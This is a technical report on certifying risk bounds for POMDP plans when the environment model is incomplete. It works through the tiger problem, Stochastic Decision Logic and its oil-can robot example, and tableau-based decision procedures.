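# Formal verification of POMDP plans under incomplete environment models

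## What does it mean to certify a plan under an incomplete model?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that cannot see the state of its world directly and whose actions have uncertain results. The theory comes from operations research, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it for problems such as guiding a robot through an office building when its turns sometimes overshoot and a corridor can look like a corner. Most of this work is about finding plans that earn a high reward on average. The goal of formal verification is instead to prove that a plan keeps the probability of a stated harm below a stated bound.

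Such a proof starts from the numbers in the model, some of which are often missing. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) poses the planning problem for an agent with "a complete and correct model" of its world. Few engineers have such a model. For example, they estimate a sensor's error rate from a limited run of tests, so the estimate carries statistical error. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, add that the best plan for one set of probabilities is usually very sensitive to small changes in them.

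### States, observations and beliefs

Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$:

- $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ a finite set of actions.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$.
- $\Omega$ is a finite set of observations, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$.

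A full description also needs an initial belief $b_0$, a probability distribution over starting states. Definitions differ in detail. For example, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives each state a single, deterministic observation, but any POMDP with noisy observations has an equivalent of this form that is only polynomially larger.

The agent never learns the state. What it can do is keep a belief state $b$, a probability for each state given everything it has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief follows from Bayes' rule:

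$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after the action, given the old belief. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ weights that probability by how likely the observation is in $s'$, and the denominator makes the results add up to one.

The tiger problem, an example from the same paper, is small enough to work by hand. A tiger is behind one of two doors, left or right, and a reward is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and it gives the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent starts at 50–50, listens, and hears the tiger on the left. The weights are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for "left" and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for "right", so the new belief in "left" is 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075) = 0.85. If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left again, the weights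 are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to 0.7225 / 0.745, about 97.0%. If it had heard the tiger on the right instead, the belief would have returned to 50%, because the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard one side than the other.

The belief is an accurate probability only to the extent that the model is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues say that it gives the true probability of being in each state because the agent computes it from a correct model. If the sensor's real accuracy is 0.7, the agent in the example still computes 97.0% after two readings from the left, but the correct figure is 84.5%.

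### Plans, and the difference between checking and finding one

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) distinguishes the system trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, from the observable history, which contains only the actions and the agent's observations. Much of the subject's difficulty arises because a plan can depend only on the observable history, but the trajectory determines whether harm occurs.

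The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions, called a "straight-line plan" in the older planning literature. With the plan "listen, listen, open the right-hand door", an agent that starts with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door meets it half the time, because what the agent hears can't change what it does.

A conditional tree branches on observations. In the tiger problem, a three-step tree has seven nodes: one first action, two second actions (one for each possible first observation) and four third actions. In a sensible tree, the agent listens twice, opens the door opposite the sound if the two readings agree, and listens once more if they conflict. The agent meets the tiger only when both readings are wrong, which has probability 0.15² = 2.25%.

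Trees grow exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps over which the plan is judged. A finite-state controller avoids this by giving the plan a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them. Kaelbling and colleagues extract one from the solution of the tiger problem. It listens until one side leads by two readings, then opens the opposite door. It needs only five memory states, one for each possible lead. Once a door has opened, the tiger moves at random to one of the two doors and the controller starts again, so it can run indefinitely. With a sensor of accuracy 0.65, the best controller waits for a lead of five and so needs more memory states. Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general bound on the size of an optimal controller relative to the size of the problem.

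Checking a plan is a different task from finding one. With the plan $\pi$ and every probability in the model $M$ fixed, there are no choices left, only chance. The probability of any complete history is a product of entries from $b_0$, $T$ and $O$, and the plan's risk over the horizon is the sum over the histories that contain the harm:

$$\mathrm{Risk}_M(\pi) = \sum_{h \,\in\, \mathrm{Bad}} \Pr\nolimits_M(h \mid \pi)$$

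A certificate concerns a single plan, wherever it came from. A person may have written the plan, or a heuristic search with no guarantees of its own may have produced it. Synthesis is the task of finding a plan, which means searching all the functions from observable histories to actions for one whose risk is low enough. The word "verification" can also refer to a stronger claim, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues use it to mean that a property holds under every strategy the agent could follow. Checking this is undecidable for POMDPs with no limit on the horizon.

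The plan also does not have to be the best available. Boutilier and colleagues describe a tradition in planning that accepts any plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold. A bound on risk is the same type of requirement.

### Gaps in the model

A model can be incomplete in several ways, and the tiger problem illustrates each. The description may omit an entry, so that the accuracy of listening could be any number from 0 to 1. It may give only an interval for that accuracy, such as 0.80 to 0.90. It may give a finite list of candidates, such as three sensor types, one of which the manufacturer fitted. Or it may describe the dynamics and the sensor in full but leave the initial belief unspecified, or specify only that the tiger is more likely to be on the left.

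The intervals for an action's outcomes constrain one another, because the outcome probabilities must sum to one. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The first probability must be at least 0.6, not 0.5, because the second cannot exceed 0.4.

One can turn a finite list of candidate models into a single POMDP by adding the index of the true candidate to the state, as a component the agent never observes. Badings and colleagues note that the tiger problem itself has this form, with one "environment" for each position of the tiger. The conversion still needs an initial belief $b_0$ over the candidates. If nobody can supply one, the resulting POMDP is still incomplete because $b_0$ is unknown.

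A *completion* is one fully specified POMDP that agrees with everything the incomplete description states. The *model class* $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all completions that a verification method considers. A *certificate* for a plan $\pi$ with bound $\delta$ is a proof that

$$\mathrm{Risk}_M(\pi) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}.$$

In logic, the description *entails* the bound, meaning that the bound is true in every completion. Queries in Stochastic Decision Logic (SDL) have this form. The proof covers only environments in the class, so the certificate gives no guarantee if the true environment is outside it, a case called misspecification.

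For the controller that waits for a lead of two, the whole calculation fits on a line. Let $p$ be the accuracy of listening, the same throughout the run, and consider the risk at the first door the agent opens. Every sequence of readings that ends in a wrong lead of two has a mirror image that ends in a correct one, and the mirror image is $(p/(1-p))^2$ times as probable. The risk is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2},$$

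whichever door hides the tiger. Parametric model checkers, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, return symbolic expressions of this sort, with the unknown probabilities left as variables. Here the risk falls as $p$ rises, so the worst completion is the one with the least accurate sensor, and the controller meets a 5% bound exactly when $p$ is at least about 0.813.

| What the description states | Worst-case risk at the first door | 5% certificate? |
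|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.85, 50–50 start | 3.0% | yes |
| Accuracy between 0.80 and 0.90 | 5.9% | no |
| Accuracy 0.82, 0.85 or 0.90 | 4.6% | yes |
| Nothing about accuracy | 100% | no |
| Accuracy 0.85, nothing about the start | 3.0% | yes |

An alternative to assuming the worst case is to put a probability distribution over the unknown accuracy and average. Badings and colleagues allow this when there is information to base the distribution on. They give a counterexample of a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg, where they see no logical justification for treating the mass as random without evidence about which values are more likely. However, assuming the worst case can be pessimistic. In the second row of the table, the certificate fails because of sensors at the bottom of the range, although most values in the range would pass.

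Gaps in the model also mean that the agent needs one plan that works in every completion, because it doesn't know which completion it is in. Having a separate good plan for each is not enough. Suppose the sensor has accuracy 0.85, but an installer may have swapped its two wires, which would make the accuracy 0.15. For each wiring there is a controller with a 3.0% risk at the first door. But a tiger on the left with correct wiring sounds exactly like a tiger on the right with swapped wiring. From a 50–50 start, any plan that is sure to open a door therefore has a risk of at least 50% under at least one of the wirings.

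### Two meanings of "risk"

The last row of the table shows that the controller needs no information about where the tiger starts, but the risk after a particular set of readings still depends on the initial belief. Suppose that belief is 90% for the left. Before the run, the risk at the first door is still 3.0%. If the readings then reach a lead of two for the right, the controller opens the left-hand door, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the tiger is behind it is 0.9 × 0.0225 / (0.9 × 0.0225 + 0.1 × 0.7225), or about 22%. The readings favor the right in roughly one run in eight. In the other seven, the controller opens the right-hand door at a risk of about 0.3%, so the average over both cases is 3.0%.

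So the same plan, in the same completely specified model, meets one 5% bound and breaks another. Before execution, the probability that harm occurs is within 5%, but the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the door it is about to open, given what it has heard, exceeds 5%.

A chance constraint limits the probability of harm over the run. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derive this probability, called "execution risk", for POMDPs and search for plans that keep it within the limit. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that a chance constraint averages over future observations, so it ignores how risk is spread among them. They credit Santana and colleagues with a partial repair, which imposes the constraint again from every belief the agent might reach before the end. In the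 tiger example, this would rule out the controller because the 22% belief is one of them.

Their own proposal has two thresholds. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over future observations, every belief the agent reaches must give the safe states a probability of at least $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.95, the controller fails if $\epsilon$ is 5% and passes if it is 15%, because about 12% of runs reach the bad belief. An advantage of this approach is that the designer must specify how often the agent may reach a belief that fails the safety threshold.

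Conversely, a plan can meet the bound at every step and still exceed it over the whole run. Suppose the controller starts again from 50–50 and keeps opening doors. Each time it opens one, its belief that the tiger is there is 3.0%, well within the bound. But the probability that it has met the tiger at least once is 5.9% after two doors and 26% after ten, and approaches 1 if the controller runs forever. We can therefore infer little about the risk over a whole run from small risks at each step unless the horizon is fixed.

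Some methods deliberately move from one meaning to the other. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a bound for a whole run from a bound $\bar\delta$ that applies at each of $M$ measurements: the probability of staying safe throughout exceeds $(1-\bar\delta)^M$. To keep the total risk $\delta$ to 5% over ten measurements, $\bar\delta$ has to be about 0.5%. (The paper's formula for choosing $\bar\delta$ has $\delta^{1/M}$ where its own inequality requires $(1-\delta)^{1/M}$, apparently a slip.) The derivation assumes that a belief which meets the bound before a measurement still meets it afterwards, but this can fail. For example, an agent that assigns a 4% probability to being in a hazard should raise it to 19% after an alarm from a sensor of accuracy 0.85. The paper acknowledges this possibility and reports that it never occurred in its simulations and experiments,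 which gives some reassurance about those systems but doesn't prove that the assumption holds for others.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) instead conditions on survival. A robot that is still operating must have been safe so far, so the method discards the unsafe part of the belief before each update. It then computes the risk at the next step given no harm up to now. This risk can differ from the one computed from the ordinary belief, which keeps the unsafe states, so a bound on one does not necessarily bound the other.

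With an incomplete model, either requirement has to hold in every completion. The second becomes much harder to meet, because each completion yields its own belief from the same observations. In the last row of the table, accuracy is 0.85 and nothing is stated about the start. If risk means the probability before execution, the controller has a certificate for its first door at 3.0%. If risk means belief after observation, no bound below 100% holds in every completion, because one completion puts the tiger on the left for certain, and two wrong readings there still lead the agent to open the left-hand door.

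## How can a logic ask about risk without a complete model?

Calculating a plan's risk requires every number in the model, but an incomplete description can be enough to prove a bound on that risk. One way to obtain certificates is therefore to design a language that can express both what engineers know about a POMDP and a bound on risk, and then to check whether the bound follows from what they know.

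*A Modal Logic for the Decision-Theoretic Projection Problem* (Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer, 2015) proposes Stochastic Decision Logic (SDL), in which a description may leave out any part of the transition probabilities, the sensor model, the rewards or the initial belief. The projection problem is to work out what an agent should believe, or what reward it should expect, after a given sequence of actions. SDL doesn't search for plans, so the plan has to come from elsewhere.

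### The logics that led to SDL

In *A Logic for Reasoning about Probabilities* (1990), Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo reasoned from incomplete probabilities using formulas built from linear inequalities, such as "rain is at least twice as probable as snow". Many probability distributions satisfy such a formula, and a conclusion follows if it holds in all of them. But the logic has no actions or sensor readings, so it can only describe a static world.

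Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque added both in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (1999). The situation calculus is a first-order language for describing what is true after a sequence of actions. With their theory, one can derive an agent's degree of belief after unreliable actions and noisy readings, even from a partial description of its initial beliefs. Work on incomplete models therefore predates 2015. Rens and colleagues point out that first-order languages in general come with no guarantee that an algorithm can answer every query, and that this theory doesn't deal with utilities.

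Rens and his coauthors worked in the opposite direction, starting from propositional languages simple enough to be decidable. The simplest is the Specification Logic of Actions with Probability (SLAP). In *SLAP*, Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer (2014) proved that their decision procedure for the logic is sound and complete and always terminates. SLAP can express the probability that an action has a certain effect, but it has no observations.

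A richer logic, SLAOP, adds observations, rewards and costs. It appeared before SLAP, in a workshop paper by Rens, Meyer and colleagues (2011), *Logic for specifying partially observable stochastic domains*. A follow-up by Rens, Lakemeyer and Meyer, *A Logic for Specifying Agent Actions and Observations with Probability*, proved soundness but only conjectured completeness. Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer (2014) then gave a sound and complete procedure in *A logic for specifying stochastic actions and observations*. With SLAOP, an engineer can specify how often a sensor gives each reading, but not what the agent should believe after receiving one.

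SDL adds belief states and the expected reward of action sequences. It also allows inequalities, so a statement about a probability can give a lower or upper limit, and the two together give an interval. In SLAP and the early version of SLAOP, such a statement gives an exact value. *A Logic for Reasoning About Decision-Theoretic Projections* (Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer, 2015), an extended version of the SDL paper, describes the treatment of incomplete models as its main contribution.

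Parametric model checkers keep unknown probabilities as variables, so Rens and colleagues overstate the contrast with SDL when they say they believe model checking requires a full specification by definition. SDL still differs in using one language for the description and the query, so anything an engineer can ask about the agent's later beliefs can also serve as a premise.

### The language and its models

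SDL describes states using *fluents*, which are features that are either true or false. The tiger problem needs only one, *left*, which is true if the tiger is behind the left door. A *world* assigns a truth value to every fluent, so $n$ fluents give $2^n$ worlds, and these are the states of the POMDP.

An SDL *structure* specifies the transition probabilities $T_a(w,w')$ and observation probabilities $O_a(w',o)$ of a POMDP whose states are worlds. It splits the POMDP's reward into a reward $Re(w)$ for being in $w$ and a cost $Co_a(w)$ for taking action $a$ there.

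The transition probabilities for an action in a given world must sum to one, or to zero if the action is impossible there. The observation probabilities must sum to one in every world the action can reach and to zero in every other world. A structure and an initial belief $b$ together form one completion.

Knowledge about the domain takes the form of *laws*. A law $\varphi \Rightarrow \Phi$ means that $\Phi$ holds in every world where $\varphi$ does. Two laws for the tiger problem are

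$$\mathit{left} \Rightarrow [\mathit{listen}]\,\mathit{left} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathit{left} \Rightarrow (\mathit{hearLeft} \mid \mathit{listen}) \ge 0.80.$$

Under the law on the left, if the tiger is behind the left-hand door, it stays there with probability 1 when the agent listens. Under the other law, the agent then hears the tiger on the left with probability at least 0.80.

The logic can express each type of gap in a model directly. The engineer leaves an entry open by writing no law for it. An interval becomes two inequalities, and a list of candidate sensors becomes a disjunction with one set of laws for each candidate. "The tiger is more likely to be on the left" becomes $B\,\mathit{left} > 0.5$, where $B$ stands for the agent's degree of belief.

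The remaining operators concern belief, time and reward:

- $B\varphi \ge p$ means that the worlds where $\varphi$ is true have a total probability of at least $p$ in the current belief state.
- $[\![a+o]\!]\,\Theta$ means that the agent can take action $a$ and observe $o$, and that $\Theta$ holds in the belief state that results.
- $\mathit{Cont}(a,o)$, which the paper reads as "consciousness continues", means that observing $o$ after $a$ has a probability above zero.
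- $U[\![a_1]\!]\cdots[\![a_k]\!] \le r$ means that the expected total reward of the action sequence $a_1,\dots,a_k$ is at most $r$.

The update is Bayes' rule, as in any POMDP. Let $b_{a,o}$ be the belief it gives after action $a$ and observation $o$. The denominator in the rule, the probability of the observation, is

$$\Pr(o \mid a,b)=\sum_{w'} O_a(w',o)\sum_{w} T_a(w,w')\,b(w).$$

If the probability of the observation is zero, there is no new belief, and $[\![a+o]\!]\,\Theta$ is false whatever $\Theta$ is. Utility has a recursive definition. For a single action it is the expected reward minus the expected cost, and for a longer sequence, with $\Lambda$ standing for the actions after the first,

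$$U_b(a,\Lambda)=\sum_{w}\bigl(Re(w)-Co_a(w)\bigr)\,b(w)+\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid a,b)\;U_{b_{a,o}}(\Lambda).$$

A description $K$ entails a sentence $\Psi$ if every structure and belief that together make all of $K$ true also make $\Psi$ true. The formal definition also ranges over the agent's actual world, but the truth of an SDL sentence never depends on which world that is, because beliefs and utilities are sums over all worlds and laws apply to all of them. SDL can therefore express how probable harm is, given what the agent has done and observed, but not that harm has occurred.

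Each completion fills in the missing probabilities, and $B$ is the belief that follows from them. The agent may not be able to compute this belief itself. If $K$ entails $B\,\mathit{harm} \le 0.05$ after some history, then an agent that knew all the missing probabilities would put the risk at 5% or less, whatever those probabilities are. The uncertainty is static because the same structure applies at every step, so the unknown probabilities stay fixed for the whole run.

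Information about later beliefs can fill a gap in an unexpected way. Suppose nobody knows how accurate listening is. However, records show that when the tiger is equally likely to be on either side and the agent hears it on the left once, it is there 85% of the time. The engineer can add this to the description directly:

$$B\,\mathit{left}=0.5 \;\wedge\; [\![\mathit{listen}+\mathit{hearLeft}]\!]\,B\,\mathit{left}=0.85.$$

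This fixes the ratio between the probability of hearing the tiger on the left when it is there and the probability of hearing it there when it isn't, at 17 to 3, but not the two probabilities themselves. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio, so after two readings from the left the belief in "left" is $1/(1+(3/17)^2)$, about 97.0%, in every completion.

A description also can't state how two unknown probabilities are related, because SDL compares each probability only with a constant. Suppose that listening is equally accurate for both doors, with an accuracy between 0.80 and 0.90. From a 50–50 start, one reading from each side should then leave the belief at 50%. The engineer can state the interval for each door, but not that the two accuracies are equal. Some completions therefore have an accuracy of 0.80 for one door and 0.90 for the other, so the description only guarantees that the belief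 is between 36% and 64%. These extra completions can prevent a certificate from being found, but they can't make one wrong.

### The oil-can robot

In the paper's running example, a robot needs oil and has an open can within reach, which it can grab, drink from or weigh. Two fluents describe the situation, *full* (the can is full) and *holding* (the robot is holding the can), so there are four worlds.

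Under Rens and colleagues' rules, the robot can grab only if it is not holding the can. Grabbing leaves a full can in the gripper with probability 0.8, an empty can in the gripper with probability 0.1, and an empty can outside it with probability 0.1. The robot can drink only if it is holding the can. Drinking empties the can, and the robot still holds it afterwards with probability 0.95. Weighing changes nothing and gives a reading of light, medium or heavy, while the other actions give an empty observation, *Nil*.

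The initial belief is only partly specified. It gives probability 0.7 to the can being full, 0.2 to its being empty and held, and 0.1 to its being empty and not held. It doesn't specify how the 0.7 divides between a full can in the gripper and a full can on the floor. The query is whether the robot, after grabbing the can, weighing it and getting a medium reading, should have a belief above 0.85 that it is holding the can:

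$$[\![\mathit{grab}+\mathit{Nil}]\!]\,[\![\mathit{weigh}+\mathit{medium}]\!]\;B\,\mathit{holding} > 0.85.$$

Let $x$ be the unstated probability that the can is full and not held, which may be anything from 0 to 0.7. The robot can grab only in the worlds where it isn't holding the can, and these have total probability $x+0.1$. Their outcomes have weights $0.8(x+0.1)$, $0.1(x+0.1)$ and $0.1(x+0.1)$. Bayes' rule divides each of these by their sum, $x+0.1$, and $x$ disappears. The belief after the grab is the same in every completion:

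| World after the grab | Belief | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, held | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Empty, held | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Empty, not held | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last three columns give the probability of each reading when the robot weighs the can. For a medium reading, the two worlds in which the robot holds the can have weights 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the other world has weight 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.033. The belief in *holding* is 0.19 / 0.2233 = 57/67, about 0.851, so the query follows from the description by a narrow margin.

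It follows because, oddly, the rules make the outcome of a grab independent of whether the can was full, so grabbing an empty can yields a full one 80% of the time. Rens, Meyer and Lakemeyer (2013), in *On the Logical Specification of Probabilistic Transition Models*, had used more natural rules for the same robot. In those, a grab succeeds with probability 0.7 if the can is full and 0.9 if it is empty, and an empty can stays empty. With these grab rules and the same sensor, $x$ no longer cancels, and the answer to the query would be no. The belief after a medium reading ranges from 0.63, if the robot certainly isn't holding a full can at the start, to 0.89, if any full can is already in its gripper.

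In another of the paper's examples, the query is whether drinking twice after the grab has a utility of at most 7. The robot gets a reward of 10 when it holds an empty can, −5 when the can is empty and not held, and 0 when the can is full. Each drink subtracts 1.

The belief when the first drink begins is the one in the table, so the first drink's expected contribution is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.5. With probability 0.9 the robot is holding the can and is able to drink. It then holds an empty can with probability 0.95, so the second drink contributes 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−6) = 8.25. The total is −0.5 + 0.9 × 8.25 = 6.925, just under the bound. Again, the unstated part of the initial belief does not affect the result.

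The calculations above assume a small correction to the printed rules, which restricts the *Nil* rule to the worlds that each action can reach. As printed, the robot observes *Nil* with probability 1 after a grab or a drink in every world. But no grab can end with a full can on the floor, and the definition of a structure requires the observation probabilities to sum to zero in a world that an action can't reach. No structure satisfies both requirements, so the printed rules are inconsistent and entail every sentence, including that the belief is at most 0.85.

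Static facts about the domain can cause the same problem. Rens and colleagues suggest that a description might include a law such as "The charging station is in sector 14". But a law in SDL ranges over all $2^n$ worlds, including those in which the charging station is somewhere else, so this law is false in every structure. SLAP avoids this because its structures can leave out impossible worlds. An engineer who uses SDL has to give those worlds an initial belief of zero and write action laws that never lead to them. For safety purposes, an inconsistent description is worse than an incomplete one, because it entails that every plan is safe. So it's sensible to check that the description is consistent before asking about risk.

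### What the answer is conditional on

The cancellation of $x$ in the first query hides the chance that the grab was impossible. The robot can't grab a can that it is already holding, so the update removes the worlds where it is holding the can. The figure of 0.851 is therefore conditional on the grab having been possible, and the description gives the probability of this only as between 0.1 and 0.8. If it is 0.1, there is a 90% chance that the robot can't carry out the first action in the query. The probability of the whole history, a possible grab followed by a medium reading, is between about 2% and 18%.

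The same thing happens more strikingly in a query from the paper's introduction, about whether the robot's belief that it is holding the can is at least 0.9 after it grabs twice. The rules give exactly 0.9, rather than the 0.99 one might expect from two attempts that each succeed with probability 0.9. A second grab is possible only if the first one failed, so the update discards the 90% of cases in which the first one succeeded and then starts again. The answer is conditional on a history that has a probability of at most 8%.

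Whether this update is reasonable depends on what the robot can detect. If the robot gets an error signal when it tries to grab a can it already holds, it should condition on the absence of that signal. But if the gripper just closes a little tighter, the robot learns nothing, and the update uses information the robot doesn't have. The method in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* that conditions on the robot's survival depends on a similar premise, that the robot would not still be operating if something had gone wrong.

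Engineers can avoid the problem by making every action possible everywhere. For example, they can add laws under which grabbing a can that is already in the gripper changes nothing. After a grab and a medium reading, the belief in *holding* now depends on $x$. It is 0.888 if the 0.7 all belongs to a full can on the floor, and 0.985 if it all belongs to a full can in the gripper. Every completion still passes the 0.85 test, now with some margin. In this example, conditioning on a possible grab made the robot look less likely to be holding the can, because it removed the cases where the robot already held it at the start. In other examples, the error could be in the opposite direction.

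When an action is impossible in some worlds, SDL's belief operator rescales the remaining worlds, but its utility operator doesn't. The sum for drinking twice has a factor of 0.9 because in 10% of cases the robot isn't holding the can when it tries to drink. Those cases add nothing to the sum after that point, and SDL doesn't divide by 0.9 to compensate. If it did, the total would be −0.5 + 8.25 = 7.75, and the bound of 7 would fail.

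Impossible updates can also make a query fail for reasons that have nothing to do with risk. Change the initial belief so that the can is full with probability 0.8 and empty and held with probability 0.2. In one completion the robot is certainly holding the can and can't grab, so the update is undefined and the sentence about the belief being above 0.85 is false. It is no longer entailed, although the belief is still 0.851 in every completion where the robot can grab. To ask only about histories that can happen, one has to put a condition in front:

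$$\mathit{Cont}(a,o) \rightarrow [\![a+o]\!]\,B\varphi \ge p.$$

### Writing a risk bound in SDL

The two risk bounds below are this report's own; Rens and colleagues don't write risk bounds in SDL. One limits the agent's belief in harm after each history, and the other limits the probability of harm before execution.

For a single history, the bound uses $B$ directly. Let *harm* be a fluent that becomes true when the harm occurs and then stays true, so that the current belief also covers harm at earlier steps. After actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and observations $o_1,\dots,o_k$, the requirement is

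$$[\![a_1+o_1]\!]\cdots[\![a_k+o_k]\!]\;B\,\mathit{harm} \le \delta.$$

For all the observations that could follow an action, SDL has quantifiers. Suppose the robot should drink only if it is probably holding the can. A requirement for the belief after weighing is

$$(\forall v)\bigl(\mathit{Cont}(\mathit{weigh},v) \rightarrow [\![\mathit{weigh}+v]\!]\,B\,\neg\mathit{holding} \le \delta\bigr).$$

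The condition with *Cont* is necessary because $v$ ranges over all four observations, including *Nil*, which weighing never produces. With the original rules, after a grab, the belief that the robot isn't holding the can is 10%. A light reading raises it to 20.4%, a medium reading raises it to 14.9%, and a heavy reading lowers it to 5.4%. A bound of 15% therefore fails for the quantified sentence. But it holds for a conditional plan in which the robot drinks after a medium or heavy reading and does something else after a light one, because the bound then has to hold only on the histories that lead to a drink.

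Bounds on each history also imply a bound before execution. If every action in a conditional tree is possible in every world where the agent might take it, then the tree's overall risk is the average of the beliefs in *harm* at its end points, weighted by the probability of each history. When all of these beliefs are at most $\delta$, so is the average. But an average of at most $\delta$ doesn't guarantee that every belief is, as the 10% and the 20.4% show. Checking every history is also laborious, since four possible observations at each step give 4,096 histories after six steps.

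The utility operator gives a bound before execution directly, for a fixed sequence of actions. The engineer replaces the rewards of the domain with a reward of 1 in harmful worlds and 0 in all others, and sets every cost to zero. The utility of the sequence is then the expected number of steps at which the agent is in a harmful world. The probability of at least one such step can't be greater than the expected number, so risk is at most $\delta$ if the description entails

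$$U[\![a_1]\!]\cdots[\![a_k]\!][\![c]\!] \le \delta.$$

The extra action $c$ is necessary because SDL counts the reward of a world only when the agent begins an action there. Without $c$, the sum would exclude any harm that results from $a_k$.

Suppose the harm is spilled oil, meaning the can is empty and not held. The plan is to grab and then drink, and weighing is the extra action. The can is full at the start, but the description doesn't specify whether the robot is holding it. Let $y$ be the probability that the robot isn't holding it at the start. A grab spills the oil with probability 0.1. If the grab doesn't spill it, the drink does with probability 0.05. The utility is $y\,(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05) = 0.145y$. This is at most 0.145, so every completion appears to meet a bound of 15%.

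The calculation goes wrong in completions where the robot may already be holding the can, because the grab is impossible if it is, and SDL counts nothing after an impossible action. In the extreme case, the description specifies that the robot is holding a full can, and so entails that the plan has zero risk. But if a real robot carries on after the pointless grab, it drinks and spills the oil in one run out of twenty. The utility is a valid upper bound on risk only if every action in the plan is possible in every world where the agent might take it.

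Adding laws under which an impossible grab or drink changes nothing removes this error but introduces another. The true risk is now $0.05 + 0.095y$, which is 14.5% in the worst completion, but the utility there is 24.5%. Oil that spills during the grab is still on the floor after the drink, so the sum counts it twice. The plan therefore meets the 15% bound, but the description doesn't entail the sentence that would prove it.

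Adding a fluent, *counted*, solves this problem. It starts false, becomes true when the agent first acts in a harmful world, and then stays true. A harmful world has a reward of 1 only while *counted* is false. Each run therefore earns at most 1 in total, so the utility is exactly the probability of harm, which is 14.5% in the worst completion. The extra fluent doubles the number of worlds.

The sensor has no effect on this calculation because the actions are fixed in advance. The utility operator sums over all possible observations, which restores the belief as it was before the observation. An engineer certifying a fixed sequence in this way can therefore leave the sensor out of the description. The sensor does matter for a conditional tree, and the utility operator can't express a choice of action that depends on an observation. SDL also has no operator for the probability of a history,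 only *Cont* for whether it is above zero, so the bounds on each history are the most direct way to certify a tree. Each SDL sentence covers a fixed number of actions, so SDL can't certify plans that can run indefinitely. Belief programs, a later type of language, allow loops.

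## How is such a query decided, and at what cost?

A description entails a query if no completion makes the description true and the query false. To decide a query in SDL, Rens and colleagues look for such a completion by adding the negation of the query to the description and testing whether the two can be true together. If they can't, the description entails the query. Trying completions one at a time wouldn't work, because an unknown probability has infinitely many possible values.

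Their procedure has two phases. The tableau phase uses rules of logic to break the combined sentence into separate cases. The inequality phase then turns each case into a system of equations and inequalities over the unknown numbers and checks whether the system has a solution. A solution is a completion in which the query is false, so the query follows only if no case has one. (The proceedings version of the paper by Rens and colleagues prints this condition the wrong way round, but the authors' own copy has it right.)

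This method cannot decide a query that is itself a law, because it would have to negate the law. SDL excludes negated laws because they would complicate the procedure. An engineer can therefore ask how strongly the robot should believe that it is holding the can, but not whether the description implies that the robot's sensor is at least 80% accurate.

### Breaking the query into cases

A tableau is a tree in which each node is a set of formulas. Its root contains the description and the negated query, and rules then add simpler formulas step by step. If a node contains $A \wedge B$, the next node also contains $A$ and $B$. If it contains $A \vee B$, the tree splits into one branch with $A$ and another with $B$.

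Beliefs change over time, so each formula also has a label that records the history to which it applies. For the oil-can robot, a label might be

$$0 \xrightarrow{\;\mathit{grab},\,\mathit{Nil}\;} 1 \xrightarrow{\;\mathit{weigh},\,\mathit{medium}\;} 2.$$

The numbers are *activity points*, and each has its own belief state. The belief in *holding* can be above 0.85 at point 1 and below 0.85 at point 2, but it cannot be both at the same point.

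If $[\![a+o]\!]\,\Theta$ holds at some point, the procedure moves $\Theta$ to the point that comes after action $a$ and observation $o$. It reuses an existing point if another formula has already led there, so everything in the description about one history constrains the same belief. A negated update becomes

$$\neg\mathit{Cont}(a,o)\;\vee\;[\![a+o]\!]\,\neg\Theta,$$

because there are two ways for an update sentence to be false. Either the agent can't observe $o$ after $a$, or it can and $\Theta$ is false afterwards.

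The query about the robot's belief after a grab and a medium reading contains two updates, so it leads to three cases:

| Case | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| No grab | *Nil* after a grab has probability 0 |
| No medium reading | After the grab, a medium reading has probability 0 |
| Bound fails | Both updates are possible, and the final belief in *holding* is at most 0.85 |

A query about a single history with $k$ updates leads to $k+1$ cases in the same way. Alternatives in the description multiply this number. For example, if a robot has three components and each could be one of three types, there are 27 combinations, so a query with two updates leads to up to $27 \times 3 = 81$ systems of inequalities.

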